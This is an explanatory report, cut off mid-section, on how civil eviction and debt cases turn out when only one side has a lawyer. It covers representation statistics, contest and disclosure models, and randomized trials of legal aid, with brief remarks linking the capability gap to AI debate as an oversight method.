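# Litigation outcomes when one side lacks a lawyer or equal resources

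## Who has a lawyer in civil court, and how an uneven case proceeds

In civil litigation, one party, the plaintiff, asks a court to order another, the defendant, to pay money, give up property or meet some other legal duty. American courts use an adversarial model in which each side finds its own evidence, makes its own arguments and exposes the other's errors, and a judge decides between them. In most eviction and debt-collection cases, though, only the plaintiff has a lawyer. Researchers have run experiments, read court files and observed court proceedings to learn how this imbalance affects outcomes. Their findings also matter for overseeing advanced AI, because some proposals have one AI system argue against another before a less capable judge.

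Both arrangements are adversarial safeguards, checks that work only if an opposing party notices and contests a false or unlawful claim. The outcome of a case does not show whether the safeguard worked. A tenant without a lawyer may lose because the tenant had no defense, or win because the landlord misplaced the lease. Judging the safeguard requires knowing who should have won, which depends on the merits, meaning what the facts and the law would support if both sides presented them fully. It also helps to know the size of the capability gap, the difference between the parties in skill, money, information and time to argue.

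### The passive judge

The adversarial model rests on a rule that American lawyers call party presentation. The parties choose the issues, and the court rules only on those. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the rule twice in six months. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a Maryland prisoner had argued that his trial lawyer was ineffective, and a federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a ground he had never raised. The Supreme Court reversed, remarking that courts "call balls and strikes" and don't get a turn at bat. It then reversed the same appeals court in a dispute over speech rules for immigration judges. In that opinion, part of the Court's *Order List* (2026) for May 26, the justices described courts as "essentially passive instruments of government". They wrote that refusing to consider points nobody argued distinguishes an adversarial system from an inquisitorial one, in which the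 judge investigates.

One reason a judge should not raise a good argument that a party has missed is fairness to the opponent, who gets no chance to reply. Miller (2023), a federal appeals judge, accepts that concern but thinks a court can meet it by asking for extra briefs. He thinks the deeper reason is neutrality, since a judge who builds a party's argument has stopped being a neutral arbiter.

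The rule assumes that the parties have lawyers. In a passage cited by the law firm Duane Morris from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), Justice Ginsburg wrote that the system presumes parties "represented by competent counsel" know what is best for them. She allowed that courts in criminal cases may depart from the rule to protect a defendant who has no lawyer, and she called the principle "supple, not ironclad". These are federal decisions, and most eviction and debt cases are heard in state and local courts, which have their own rules on how far a judge may help. In all of these courts, though, a defense plays no part in the decision if neither the defendant nor the judge raises it.

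### Why courts seldom appoint a lawyer

A poor person facing a serious criminal charge gets a lawyer at public expense, but the Constitution gives no similarly broad right in civil cases. Pollock traces the history in *Right to Counsel*, a chapter of a 2026 guide for housing advocates. In 1967 the Supreme Court recognized a right to counsel for children in delinquency cases, which are civil in form but close to criminal. In 1981 it declined to recognize a general right for parents facing the loss of parental rights. In 2011, in *Turner v. Rogers*, it declined to do so for parents facing jail over unpaid child support, noting that its precedents presumed a right to a civil lawyer only where incarceration was at stake, and not always then. Because the Court has also found no fundamental right to housing, Pollock thinks a federal right to counsel in eviction cases is highly unlikely for the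 foreseeable future.

In *Turner*, the court was concerned that giving a lawyer to the parent who owed money could "create an asymmetry of representation" (quoted in Indiana Courts, 2011), because the parent seeking payment might also be poor and have no lawyer. That asymmetry already exists in eviction and debt cases, where the plaintiff is the side with a lawyer.

States and cities may go further than the Constitution requires. *Tenant Right to Counsel*, a page kept by the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC), counts 28 jurisdictions with public right-to-counsel programs, which offer free lawyers to eligible tenants facing eviction. Cost limits the spread of these programs. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money to civil legal aid, estimates an average cost of $2,000 to $2,500 per eviction case and a total of $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion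 nationwide.

### How many people have one

NCCRC, which campaigns for free lawyers in civil cases, is also the source of the most widely used representation rates. *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023, revised October 2024) gives averages of 4% for tenants and 83% for landlords. NCCRC collected local rates from consultants' reports, university studies, court data, court-watching projects and one newspaper's analysis, rather than surveying courts itself. The averages match a simple mean of the table's 38 tenant rates and 34 landlord rates, so Boulder has the same weight as New York City, and Detroit is counted both by itself and as part of Michigan.

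The averages are rough, but landlords had lawyers far more often than tenants in every place counted. The share of tenants with a lawyer ranges from 0% in Maricopa County, Arizona, to 20% in Maine, and the share of landlords from 59% in Kern County, California, to 100% in Denver and Nashville. For places that now have a right-to-counsel program, the coalition used earlier figures where it could find them. It has very little data from suburban and rural areas, where fewer landlords may have lawyers. Some of those areas let an experienced agent who is not a lawyer appear for the landlord, so a low lawyer rate there does not necessarily mean the two sides are evenly matched.

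Other publications repeat these numbers more often than they confirm them. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) cites NCCRC for the averages and adds that in New York City, before its program, 1% of tenants and 95% to 99% of landlords had lawyers. NCCRC's current figure for landlords is 84%. If the newer compilation is right, an older rule of thumb that 10% of tenants and 90% of landlords had lawyers overstated the share for tenants.

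Data on debt cases are more limited. *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data*, citing the Pew Charitable Trusts' research on state and local courts, reports that nearly all plaintiffs have lawyers, while often fewer than 4% of defendants do. Pew warns that comprehensive state-level data are lacking, so this is a typical figure rather than a national count.

### An eviction case, step by step

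A hypothetical tenant is two months behind on rent of $1,000, and the heating in the apartment has not worked since autumn. Procedure varies by state, but the case would broadly proceed as follows.

The landlord first sends a notice demanding that the tenant pay the rent or move out. ACLU's *No Eviction Without Representation* reports that many tenants leave at this point, or soon after the landlord files in court, because they misunderstand their rights or their chances. A lawyer could tell the tenant that a notice is not a court order and check whether it gave her the time the law requires.

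If she stays, the landlord files a complaint. According to Pollock, courts do not screen these filings for legal flaws, so a defective notice or an unlawful fee goes through unless someone objects. The next step is service, the formal delivery of the court papers to her. Faulty service can be a defense, but she would have to know that, and she may never have seen the papers.

Then she must respond by filing a written answer, coming to court on the date in the papers, or both. The ACLU found that tenants do neither in at least half of cases. Work, childcare and distrust of courts keep some away, and others do not know that they have a defense. The plaintiff then usually wins a default judgment, which is a judgment entered because the defendant did not answer or appear, usually without the court examining the claim. This may be the stage where lacking a lawyer matters most, because every issue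 the defendant could have contested goes uncontested.

Suppose the tenant does come to court. Many courts send tenants without lawyers into the hallway to talk with the landlord's lawyer before they see the judge. Pollock, who coordinates NCCRC and argues for its cause, writes that tenants often face pressure there to accept the landlord's terms. She might sign an agreement to pay $2,000 and leave within two weeks without ever mentioning the heating, though in many places a landlord's failure to make repairs is a defense to nonpayment. The landlord's lawyer often works in that hallway every week. Many landlords are repeat players, parties that bring many similar cases and can invest in winning them.

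If the two sides don't settle, the judge holds a hearing, which can be very short. A lawyer for the tenant could ask for more time, demand the landlord's payment records, question whether every payment was credited, or argue that the repairs reduce what she owes. According to Pollock, even if the tenant is certain to leave, three things are still undecided: whether the eviction goes on her record, whether she also owes a money judgment, and how long she has to move.

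An eviction judgment is a court order that gives the landlord the right to take back the home. If the tenant does not leave, an officer such as a sheriff or bailiff removes her. A lawyer can still appeal or ask the court to delay the removal or set aside a default judgment, but at this stage deadlines are short and some defenses can no longer be raised.

### A debt case

A hypothetical borrower stops paying a credit card with $2,400 outstanding. The bank sells the account to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts at a discount and collects on them, and the debt buyer sues the borrower.

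The complaint states a name and an amount. Pew wants courts to make plaintiffs show that they are suing the right person for the right amount, which many courts do not require at the outset. Service matters even more here than in an eviction, because a landlord knows where the tenant lives, while a debt buyer may have a five-year-old address. The borrower may therefore first hear of the suit when her bank account is frozen.

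If the papers reach her, she has to answer by a deadline. A lawyer would ask whether the debt is hers, whether the plaintiff can prove it owns the account, how it calculated the amount, and whether the time limit for suing has passed. The borrower may know only that she once had a card with that bank. Most people in her position do not respond, and the plaintiff wins by default. If she goes to court, the plaintiff's lawyer may offer her a payment plan in the hallway. If she accepts, she may concede a debt that the plaintiff could not have proved at a hearing.

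After judgment, the plaintiff can ask the court to take part of the defendant's wages (garnishment), take the money in her bank account or seize her property. The law protects some income, including most federal benefits, but she must sometimes claim that protection herself, and this is the last point at which a lawyer could change what she pays.

### Full representation and limited help

"Having a lawyer" can mean full representation or limited help. In full representation, a lawyer handles the whole case. Pollock describes this as doing whatever best serves the tenant's goals, which may mean contesting the case at a hearing, negotiating, or finding money for the rent. Limited help, also called unbundled assistance, covers part of the work, such as giving advice, drafting an answer, or representing the client for a day. In a lawyer-for-the-day program, lawyers wait at the courthouse and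 help only with that day's negotiation or hearing. Legal aid offices have long given full service to the cases they judge strongest and less or nothing to the rest.

The timing of legal help matters as much as its scope. *Disrupting the Eviction System* (Benfer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 right-to-counsel programs and found that in seven a lawyer could help at any point in the process, while several others supplied one only at the filing or hearing stage. In every program, the tenant had to make contact first. A lawyer who waits at the courthouse cannot prevent a default judgment against a tenant who does not come to court. A research trial that compares full representation with limited help does not measure how much a lawyer helps compared with no help at all.

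### Why simple comparisons mislead

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, explain why comparing court files of people with and without lawyers fails to measure a lawyer's effect. People who get lawyers differ from those who do not in ways that also affect results, a problem known as selection. Similarly, neighborhoods with more police may have more crime without the police being the cause.

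Litigants, lawyers, legal aid offices and judges all affect which cases get a lawyer, and their choices can skew comparisons between people with and without one. A tenant who calls three legal aid offices until one picks up is probably organized and persistent, and might have done better than average without a lawyer. A lawyer whose pay depends on winning looks for strong cases. Legal aid offices with more applicants than staff may also take the strongest cases, or they may turn away both sure winners and sure losers to focus on cases where they think they can change the result. A judge who can appoint lawyers may do so for the litigants with the worst prospects, which would make lawyers appear to harm their clients. Because these choices bias raw comparisons in opposite directions, Greiner and Pattanayak think nobody can say in general whether the comparisons overstate or understate lawyers'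 effect. Statistical adjustment does not solve the problem, because court files rarely record effort, articulateness or persistence.

The choice of cases can also distort the comparison. Many researchers counted only cases that reached a hearing. If lawyers keep tenants from defaulting, or persuade those with weak cases to settle, they change which cases reach a hearing, and the sample leaves out part of their effect.

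Random assignment keeps selection from biasing the comparison. If a legal aid office has 1,000 eligible applicants and room for 500, it can choose them by lottery. Apart from chance differences, the applicants who are offered help then match those who are not in persistence, strength of case and every other trait, measured or not, so a later difference in results comes from the offer. The researcher also has to decide in advance what help the office will offer and at what stage.

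### The offer and the use

Researchers can randomly offer people a lawyer, but they can't ethically force anyone to use one or stop anyone from finding one elsewhere. As a result, some people who get an offer never follow it up, and some who don't get one find a lawyer on their own. Comparing people by whether they ended up with a lawyer would bring back selection bias, because those who did may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their cases.

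The effect of the offer is the difference in outcome between those randomly offered a lawyer and those not, whether or not they used one. It measures what a program can control. Greiner and Pattanayak imagine a provider whose clients do superbly, but only 3% of the people it approaches ever become clients; looking at those clients alone would hide the failure. The effect of use is the effect of having the lawyer on people who have one because of the offer. The standard calculation is

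$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{difference in take-up}}$$

In a hypothetical trial, 500 tenants are offered a lawyer and 500 are not. Of those with an offer, 80% end up with a lawyer; of the rest, 20% find one elsewhere. Eviction judgments go against 38% of the first group and 50% of the second. The offer therefore lowers the judgment rate by 12 percentage points and raises the share of tenants with a lawyer by 60 points. The estimated effect of having a lawyer is 12 divided by 0.6, or a 20-point reduction. Because of the offer, 300 more tenants have lawyers and 60 fewer have judgments against them, which is one judgment prevented for every five additional tenants represented.

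Dividing the effect of the offer by the gap in take-up assumes that the offer changes results only by changing who has a lawyer. This could easily be false, because a tenant who hears that help is available might decide to go to court, avoid a default, and never meet the lawyer. The estimate would then include the effect of going to court and be too high. The division also assumes that the offer doesn't deter anyone from using a lawyer they would otherwise have had. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimate describes only people whose use of a lawyer depended on the offer. They may differ from people who would have found a lawyer anyway and from those who would never have had one. A small gap in take-up also magnifies chance errors. If the gap is 10 points, an error of 2 points in the effect of the offer becomes an error of 20 points in the effect of using a lawyer. Greiner and Pattanayak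 therefore treat estimates of the effect of use with more caution than estimates of the effect of the offer.

Neither number measures how lawyers affect the system beyond a single case. If one client's appeal forces an agency to change its rules, people who got no offer also benefit, and comparing the two groups will not show that benefit.

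## What theory predicts when one side argues better

An experiment can show how much a lawyer changes results, but not why, or what would happen if the gap between the parties were ten times wider. Economists have studied those questions with two kinds of model. In contest models, each side's effort raises its chance of winning. In disclosure models, each side chooses which facts to show the judge. The merits matter in both, but the models differ on how far skill or money can defeat a party who is in the right.

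### Litigation as a contest

Katz, in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, models two parties who dispute a fixed sum. Each spends on legal research, research produces arguments, and the judge finds for the side that seems to her to have the stronger case. The plaintiff wins if and only if

$$P(X) + M > D(Y) + S\,u$$

Here $X$ is the amount of legal work the plaintiff buys and $Y$ the amount the defendant buys. $P(X)$ and $D(Y)$ are the numbers of arguments that this work produces, with diminishing returns, so each further unit of work adds fewer arguments than the last. $M$ stands for the merits: the facts, the law and the general attitudes of judges. Katz measures $M$ in arguments, as the head start that the plaintiff has before anyone does any research. A negative $M$ is a head start for the defendant. The random term $u$ covers everything the parties can't predict, such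 as the background of the particular judge, and $S$ sets how much that randomness matters. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $u$, the plaintiff's chance of winning is

$$q = F\!\left(\frac{P(X) + M - D(Y)}{S}\right)$$

Katz gives an example in which $P(X) = \alpha \log X$, $D(Y) = \beta \log Y$ and $F$ is the S-shaped logistic curve. With $S$ set to 1, the odds of a plaintiff's win (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are

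$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{M}\,\frac{X^{\alpha}}{Y^{\beta}}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much each side's work improves its odds. If both equal $a$, the odds are the merit ratio times the $a$-th power of the effort ratio. When $a$ is 0, effort makes no difference. When $a$ is 1, a party that doubles its effort doubles its odds, and if the merits are even, its chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

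In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) use a different formula with the same inputs, the true degree of fault and each side's effort. They define justice as an outcome in which the plaintiff's relative success equals the defendant's degree of fault. Whether litigation meets that standard depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. In Katz's example, a larger $a$ makes effort more decisive.

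### A strong defense against a stronger opponent

The hypothetical tenant owes $2,000, and her heating has not worked since autumn. Suppose the merits favor her 3 to 1, so she would win 75% of the time against an equally capable landlord. If the landlord's advantage in effort is $g$, her odds of winning are $3 \times (1/g)^a$.

| Landlord's advantage | Tenant's odds if a = 0.5 | Tenant's chance if a = 0.5 | Tenant's odds if a = 1 | Tenant's chance if a = 1 |
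|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 49% | 0.3 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 23% | 0.03 | 3% |

The landlord cancels the tenant's better case with a threefold advantage if $a$ is 1, and with a ninefold advantage if $a$ is 0.5. The formula does not give the value of $a$, so researchers have to estimate it from cases. They cannot do so from a loss rate alone, because a tenfold advantage at $a = 1$ and a hundredfold advantage at $a = 0.5$ both leave the tenant with a 23% chance of winning.

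If the tenant makes no effort and the landlord makes any, her odds of winning are zero, however strongly the merits favor her. This result, which resembles a default judgment, comes from the logarithm in the example. Katz's general rule doesn't imply it, because a party who does no research still keeps the head start $M$. If arguments grew with the logarithm of one plus effort, a tenant favored 3 to 1 on the merits who made no effort against a landlord's nine units would have odds of 3 to 10 at $a = 1$, or a 23% chance.

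Both versions resemble real court practice. An absent defendant gets some benefit from the merits of her case if the court checks the claim before entering a default judgment, but none if it enters the judgment on request. Because American courts generally leave it to the parties to raise issues, the version in which a party who makes no effort always loses is probably closer to ordinary eviction and debt practice.

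### How much each side decides to spend

The table treats effort as fixed. In Katz's model the parties choose it, and each keeps spending until one more argument costs as much as it is likely to bring in. An argument is most likely to change the result in a close case, so the parties spend the most on close cases. If the underdog spends a little more, the case becomes closer and the favorite also spends more, but if the favorite spends a little more, the case becomes more lopsided and the underdog spends less.

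Katz proves that these reactions don't cancel an advantage. A party whose legal costs rise does less legal work and ends up with a lower chance of winning, even after the opponent adjusts. Having less at stake has the same effect. Katz presents the result as a formal confirmation of Marc Galanter's argument that repeat players have a systematic advantage over people who go to court once.

In the logistic example with a common $a$, Katz's conditions imply that both sides spend the same number of dollars, so the side that pays less per unit of legal work gets proportionately more of it. A landlord who pays a tenth of what the tenant pays per unit therefore has a tenfold advantage in effort. Each side spends the stakes times $a\,q(1-q)$. With $2,000 at stake, $a = 1$ and merits of 3 to 1 for the tenant, parties with equal unit costs spend $375 each. If a unit of legal work costs the landlord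 a hundredth of what it costs the tenant, they spend about $57 each. The case now looks barely contested, although the tenant's defense is as good as before. Many short, barely contested cases in a court are therefore weak evidence that the defendants had no defense.

Some parties will spend nothing. Katz notes that a small grievance may not be worth suing over and a likely loss may not be worth defending, but mostly sets those cases aside. Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, include the plaintiff's decision to sue and the defendant's decision to defend in the contest. They find that the case for fee shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, depends heavily on the parameter that describes the legal technology, which roughly corresponds to $a$ here.

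That parameter also affects who shows up. If $a$ is 2 in Katz's example, a party with less than an even chance would spend more on the fight than it is worth, and would do better not to appear. So a tenant who misses her hearing may have misunderstood the papers or correctly judged that she was outmatched, and court records show the same default in both cases.

Katz's model also predicts that a more erratic judge raises the underdog's chances if both parties face similar diminishing returns. This helps an underdog with a hopeless case as well as one with a good defense, so more wins for the weaker side do not necessarily mean better justice.

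### When competition brings out the facts

Disclosure models assume that a party can show or withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a landlord's ledger might show two missed payments, one or none. A landlord whose ledger shows two will produce it. The judge expects this and takes silence to mean that the ledger shows one or none, so a landlord whose ledger shows one also gains by producing it. The judge can then infer from silence that the tenant missed no payments. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling, and it doesn't require an opponent.

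This requires the judge to know that the ledger exists, understand what the landlord wants and treat silence with suspicion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between parties can make up for a judge who lacks that knowledge and skepticism. They found that in general it can't, but that it can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a lawsuit over a fixed sum, the parties' interests are about as opposed as they can be, because one side loses every dollar the other wins.

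Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, explain why a judge can reach the right answer even if she believes whatever she sees and never wonders what is missing. Any piece of evidence favors one litigant or the other, so one of them will want the court to see it. The argument also requires that both litigants be known to have access to all the verifiable evidence, and that presenting it cost little compared with the stakes.

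When only one side has a lawyer, access is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the landlord leaves a payment off the account, and the tenant has lost the receipt or doesn't know to bring it. A trusting judge will count the payment as missed. If tenants whose payments were left off produce a receipt 20% of the time, the judge gets the other 80% of these cases wrong, even though the parties' interests are fully opposed and nobody has forged anything.

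A party may also have a document without knowing whether it helps. In the model in *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017), only the judge and any lawyer a party hires can observe the legal strength of the case, which includes how the law treats the evidence. A party with a lawyer can tell whether a document helps and how the case would stand without it. Suppose the tenant has a text message telling the landlord that she was withholding rent because of the heating. It might prove that she gave notice of the defect, or it might serve mainly as an admission that she didn't pay. Without advice, she may hide the message even if it would have won her the case.

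A judge's skepticism is only a partial remedy. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin 1994) shows that unraveling weakens when the arbitrator can't verify what the parties know. A party who says nothing may be hiding a bad fact or may have no facts. A suspicious judge would then punish ignorance along with concealment, and the unrepresented party is more likely to be ignorant.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider using partisans to gather evidence. However, according to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less because it expects the other to reveal more, and additional parties can leave a decision maker worse off.

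When the conditions do hold, disclosure models predict that money and polish matter much less than contest models predict. A receipt proves that a tenant paid, no matter who presents it. Once she can produce it, a landlord with a hundred times her resources does no better on that point than one with ten times her resources. The landlord can still benefit from a larger budget by making the decisive fact harder to find, for instance by burying it among thousands of pages.

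### Who should have to prove the point

The burden of proof is the rule that determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open, as it often does. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works strictly better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can place the burden on the better-informed party and learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

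A party's failure to produce evidence tells a court more when that party would probably have the evidence if it existed. Take a debt case in which the debt is as likely to be valid as not. If the debt is valid, the debt buyer could produce the contract 90% of the time. If it is invalid, there is no contract to produce. When the debt buyer produces nothing, the chance that the debt is valid falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose the dispute is over whether the borrower has already paid, again with even odds, and that a borrower who paid can find proof only 20% of the time. When she produces nothing, the chance that she paid falls only to 44%. A court that ruled against whoever produced nothing would be right about 91% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second.

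Demougin and Fluet work through a fuller version in which a patient sues a physician for negligence. Both sides have the basic evidence, and each may also have access to further evidence. In one numerical example, the basic evidence is about 0.9 times as likely to arise after negligence as after proper care, so on its own it slightly favors the physician. If the physician has access to the further evidence 80% of the time and the patient 60%, and neither produces it, the ratio rises to about 1.2 and the physician should lose. With the same basic evidence but the access rates reversed, the ratio falls to about 0.65 and the patient should lose.

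The result depends on several assumptions:

- Parties can hide evidence but can't fabricate it.
- The court has a reasonable idea of how likely each side is to have the missing evidence, and understands why a party would keep quiet.
- The basic evidence is mixed, so that further evidence could change the result.
- Producing that evidence costs less than the amount in dispute.

Demougin and Fluet look for the rule that gives potential wrongdoers the best incentive to take care, which is a narrower aim than accuracy in general. In their model, courts disregard what they know about how often defendants of a given type misbehave.

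Even with all this in place, a court can fall into a bad pattern that sustains itself. If physicians expect to lose on the basic evidence, those with good evidence will produce it, and the court is right to be suspicious of those who don't. That pattern also sustains itself, and it is the better one. But physicians who expect to win on the basic evidence have no reason to spend money on more, so the court can infer little from their silence and can justify ruling for them. Demougin and Fluet conclude that the law can steer courts toward the better pattern by stating who bears the burden of proof. Alternatively, a more active judge can announce during the case how she will rule if no more evidence arrives, though this would depart from the passive role that American courts prefer.

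Hay and Spier, in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, focus on cost and find that a properly assigned burden reduces litigation spending. Default judgments fit the theory poorly on either ground. A debt buyer can usually get the account records more easily than the borrower can, yet when the borrower does not respond, the court treats her silence as a concession and often requires little proof from the debt buyer.

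### Predictions that data can test

In these models, a party with good merits can lose in two ways. She may be absent, so nobody raises her defense, or she may be present but argue it too weakly to win. Suppose 100 tenants each have merits of 3 to 1 in their favor and face landlords with a tenfold advantage, and half the tenants don't respond. At $a = 0.5$, about 24 win. If all 100 came to court without lawyers, 49 would win, and if all had lawyers as good as the landlords', 75 would. Absence and weakness therefore account for about 25 lost wins each. At $a = 1$ the figures are 12, 23 and 75, so weakness accounts for most of the lost wins even though half the tenants defaulted.

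A high default rate therefore doesn't show that absence is the main problem. Comparing kinds of help is a better test. If absence causes most losses, limited help that gets an answer filed or brings the tenant to court should achieve most of the gains of full representation, and the lawyer's skill should matter little. If weakness causes most losses, tenants who appear alone should keep losing cases they ought to win, and full representation should do much better than limited help. In the example with $a = 0.5$, lawyers who help only tenants already in court would raise the number of wins from 24 to no more than 37 or 38.

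The models also differ on whether the stronger side's advantage levels off as the gap grows, which matters as much for debates between AI systems as for courts. In the contest formula, each tenfold increase in the gap divides the weaker side's odds by 3.2 if $a$ is 0.5 and by 10 if $a$ is 1, however large the gap already is. The weaker side's win rate eventually flattens out only because it can't fall below zero, so researchers should look for a real leveling-off in the odds. In a disclosure model, the advantage stops growing once the weaker side can find and present the decisive fact, and a party just short of that point loses almost everything.

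Other features of a case could also limit how far the weaker side's chances fall. There may be only a few good arguments to make, so further spending would not help. The judge may also investigate the case. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* models the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as a matter of degree. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the decision rests on the judge's own inquiry, which would favor the tenant 75% of the time. Her chance against a hundredfold advantage at $a = 1$ would then be 39% instead of 3%, and it could not fall below 37.5% however large her opponent's advantage.

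These predictions are hard to test on real cases. Katz points out that researchers can't directly observe how close a case was or which side was the underdog, and that spending affects which cases reach trial as well as who wins them. Katz's model also leaves out settlement, which is how many tenants' cases end. A separate bargaining model of tenants' lawyers addresses settlement. Randomly assigning lawyers solves part of the problem, because it changes one side's capability without changing the merits. But it doesn't show what the merits were, and most randomized trials compare only two levels of help, which is too few to trace how the advantage grows.

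## Randomized trials from the 1960s to the 2010s

Very few researchers have assigned lawyers at random. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of attempts to measure what lawyers achieve in civil cases and trusted only two, both of them randomized. One came from juvenile courts in the 1960s and the other from a New York housing court in the 1990s. Later trials in Massachusetts and California covered unemployment benefits and evictions. The results range from a very large benefit to no measurable benefit.

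### Two juvenile courts and a housing court

W. Vaughan Stapleton and Lee Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to children facing delinquency proceedings in two courts, which they called Gotham and Zenith in their 1972 book. The control groups got no legal help. In Zenith, the delinquency rate was 56% without the offer and 40% with it, a statistically significant difference. In Gotham, the offer had no discernible effect.

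Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, recount how Stapleton and Teitelbaum explained the contrast. Gotham's procedures were informal and centered on the judge, and judges there discouraged lawyers from formally asserting a child's rights, such as the right to confront witnesses or to keep out hearsay. Stapleton and Teitelbaum rejected other explanations using qualitative evidence. They had randomly assigned lawyers within each court, but the courts' procedures could not be randomly assigned. Still, their explanation fits the idea of an adversarial safeguard, because a lawyer who can't object doesn't restore that check.

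Carroll Seron and three colleagues ran the first randomized trial of lawyers for tenants. In 1993 and 1994 they recruited 268 low-income tenants at Manhattan's housing court and randomly offered half of them a lawyer. Their 2001 article is most often quoted as finding judgments against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of tenants without one. Chance would almost never produce a 29-point gap among that many people. As worded, though, these figures describe tenants who had a lawyer, not all those offered one, so the effect of the offer was probably smaller. The trial's main weakness is that recruiting at the courthouse left out tenants who default.

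### Unemployment appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak's own first randomized trial concerned unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic in which law students represent clients under faculty supervision, let them draw lots to decide who would be offered representation among about 200 people with disputed claims awaiting hearings before an administrative law judge. Although these hearings are called appeals, the judge hears the evidence anew, so each works like a small trial.

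The clinic's offer had no statistically significant effect on a claimant's chance of winning, and it delayed the decision by about two weeks on average. Greiner and Pattanayak don't claim that the offer had no effect on winning, only that they would probably have detected a large one. They are more confident about the delay, which probably hurt some clients. The state had wrongly denied benefits to about a third of the clinic's clients, who would eventually win but now had to wait longer. They recorded when the judge decided, not when the first check arrived, so they had to assume that a later decision meant later payment. They concluded that the clients might have been better off financially without the offer.

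Critics objected that many claimants in the control group had found lawyers elsewhere, so the trial partly compared one set of represented claimants with another. This overlap makes the effect of an offer of representation smaller than the effect of having a lawyer. For example, if 90% of claimants with an offer and 50% of those without one end up with a lawyer, and having a lawyer raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the offer raises it by only 8. A small trial could easily miss an effect of that size.

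Greiner and Pattanayak reply that studies should generally measure the effect of offers of legal help, because offers are all that a clinic controls. In their webinar slides, *Randomized Evaluation in Access To Justice*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) compare the offer to a postcard urging people to vote, since a campaign can choose who gets the postcard but not who reads it.

That answer is useful to a clinic director deciding where to send students, but it doesn't tell a claimant whether a lawyer would help. Greiner and Pattanayak said they could reach no firm conclusion about that. They noted that excellent lawyers might make no measurable difference if the clinic's intake attracted unusually capable clients, the hearings were manageable without a lawyer, or the issues were simple. If either of the last two explanations is right, a claimant could get the right result alone, and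 a finding of no effect would reflect well on the tribunal.

### The Massachusetts District Court trial

In 2008 a task force of the Boston Bar Association proposed nine pilot projects to show how a right to a lawyer in civil cases might work. It found money for two, both in eviction cases outside Boston. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy evaluated them without pay, on condition that they could publish whatever they found.

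Massachusetts law gives a tenant's lawyer a fair number of options. It allows a defense based on missing repairs, and it automatically postpones the trial by two weeks if the tenant files a timely request for the landlord's evidence (discovery). Without that request, the court sets the trial for the first available date at least ten days after the landlord files.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, reported the trial in a District Court, which hears many kinds of case. The legal aid office wrote to tenants soon after landlords sued them, then kept only the cases it thought full representation would turn from a loss into a win. Most of the tenants attended a session of two to three hours where staff lawyers explained the process and helped them fill out an answer and a discovery request. After this limited help, the researchers randomly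 offered full representation to 76 of the 129 tenants. Of those 76, 93% accepted, while 4% of the other 53 found full representation elsewhere.

Landlords got the home back in 34% of the cases in which the tenant was offered a lawyer and 62% of the cases without an offer, a difference of 28 percentage points. Using statistical models, Greiner and colleagues estimated the reduction at between 17 and 39 points. Dividing the 28-point difference by the difference between the two groups in the share of tenants who used a lawyer gives an effect of using one of about 31 points.

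In cases that were mainly about money, tenants with an offer also came out further ahead, by an average of 9.4 months' rent relative to what the landlord claimed, compared with 1.9 months for tenants without one. This estimate is much less precise, with an interval for the difference of 0.7 to 13.2 months. Results varied very widely among tenants with an offer, so a few very large wins may account for much of their average.

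The effect on court judgments was about twice the effect on who kept the home. Courts entered a judgment for possession against 77% of the control group and 18% of the offered group, according to Greiner and colleagues' slides. But landlords recovered the home in 62% of control cases, so at least 15% of control tenants stayed despite a judgment. In the offered group, roughly a sixth or more of tenants left without a judgment against them. Avoiding a judgment is still valuable, because a judgment can count against a tenant who applies to rent another home. But a study that counts only judgments may greatly overstate how many people a lawyer keeps housed.

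The offer lengthened cases from an average of 69 days to 104 but did not increase the judge's workload. The judge dealt with each case an average of 1.4 times in the offered group and 2.0 times in the control group.

Most of the control group had received help with an answer, yet full representation still made a very large difference. Under the test that contest models suggest, this result suggests that these tenants' main problem was weak argument rather than absence. However, the legal aid office had picked cases where it expected full representation to make a large difference, so the 28-point difference doesn't apply to tenants in general.

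### The Housing Court trial

The second pilot involved a different legal aid office and a different part of the state. A specialist Housing Court resolved about 90% of the cases that reached litigation. The sample was 184 tenants and other occupants, of whom 85 got an offer of full representation and 99 did not. About 60% of the cases concerned unpaid rent, 27% alleged misconduct, and 12% followed a foreclosure. Slightly more than half of the occupants joined the pilot before the landlord sued, when they had received only a notice to leave.

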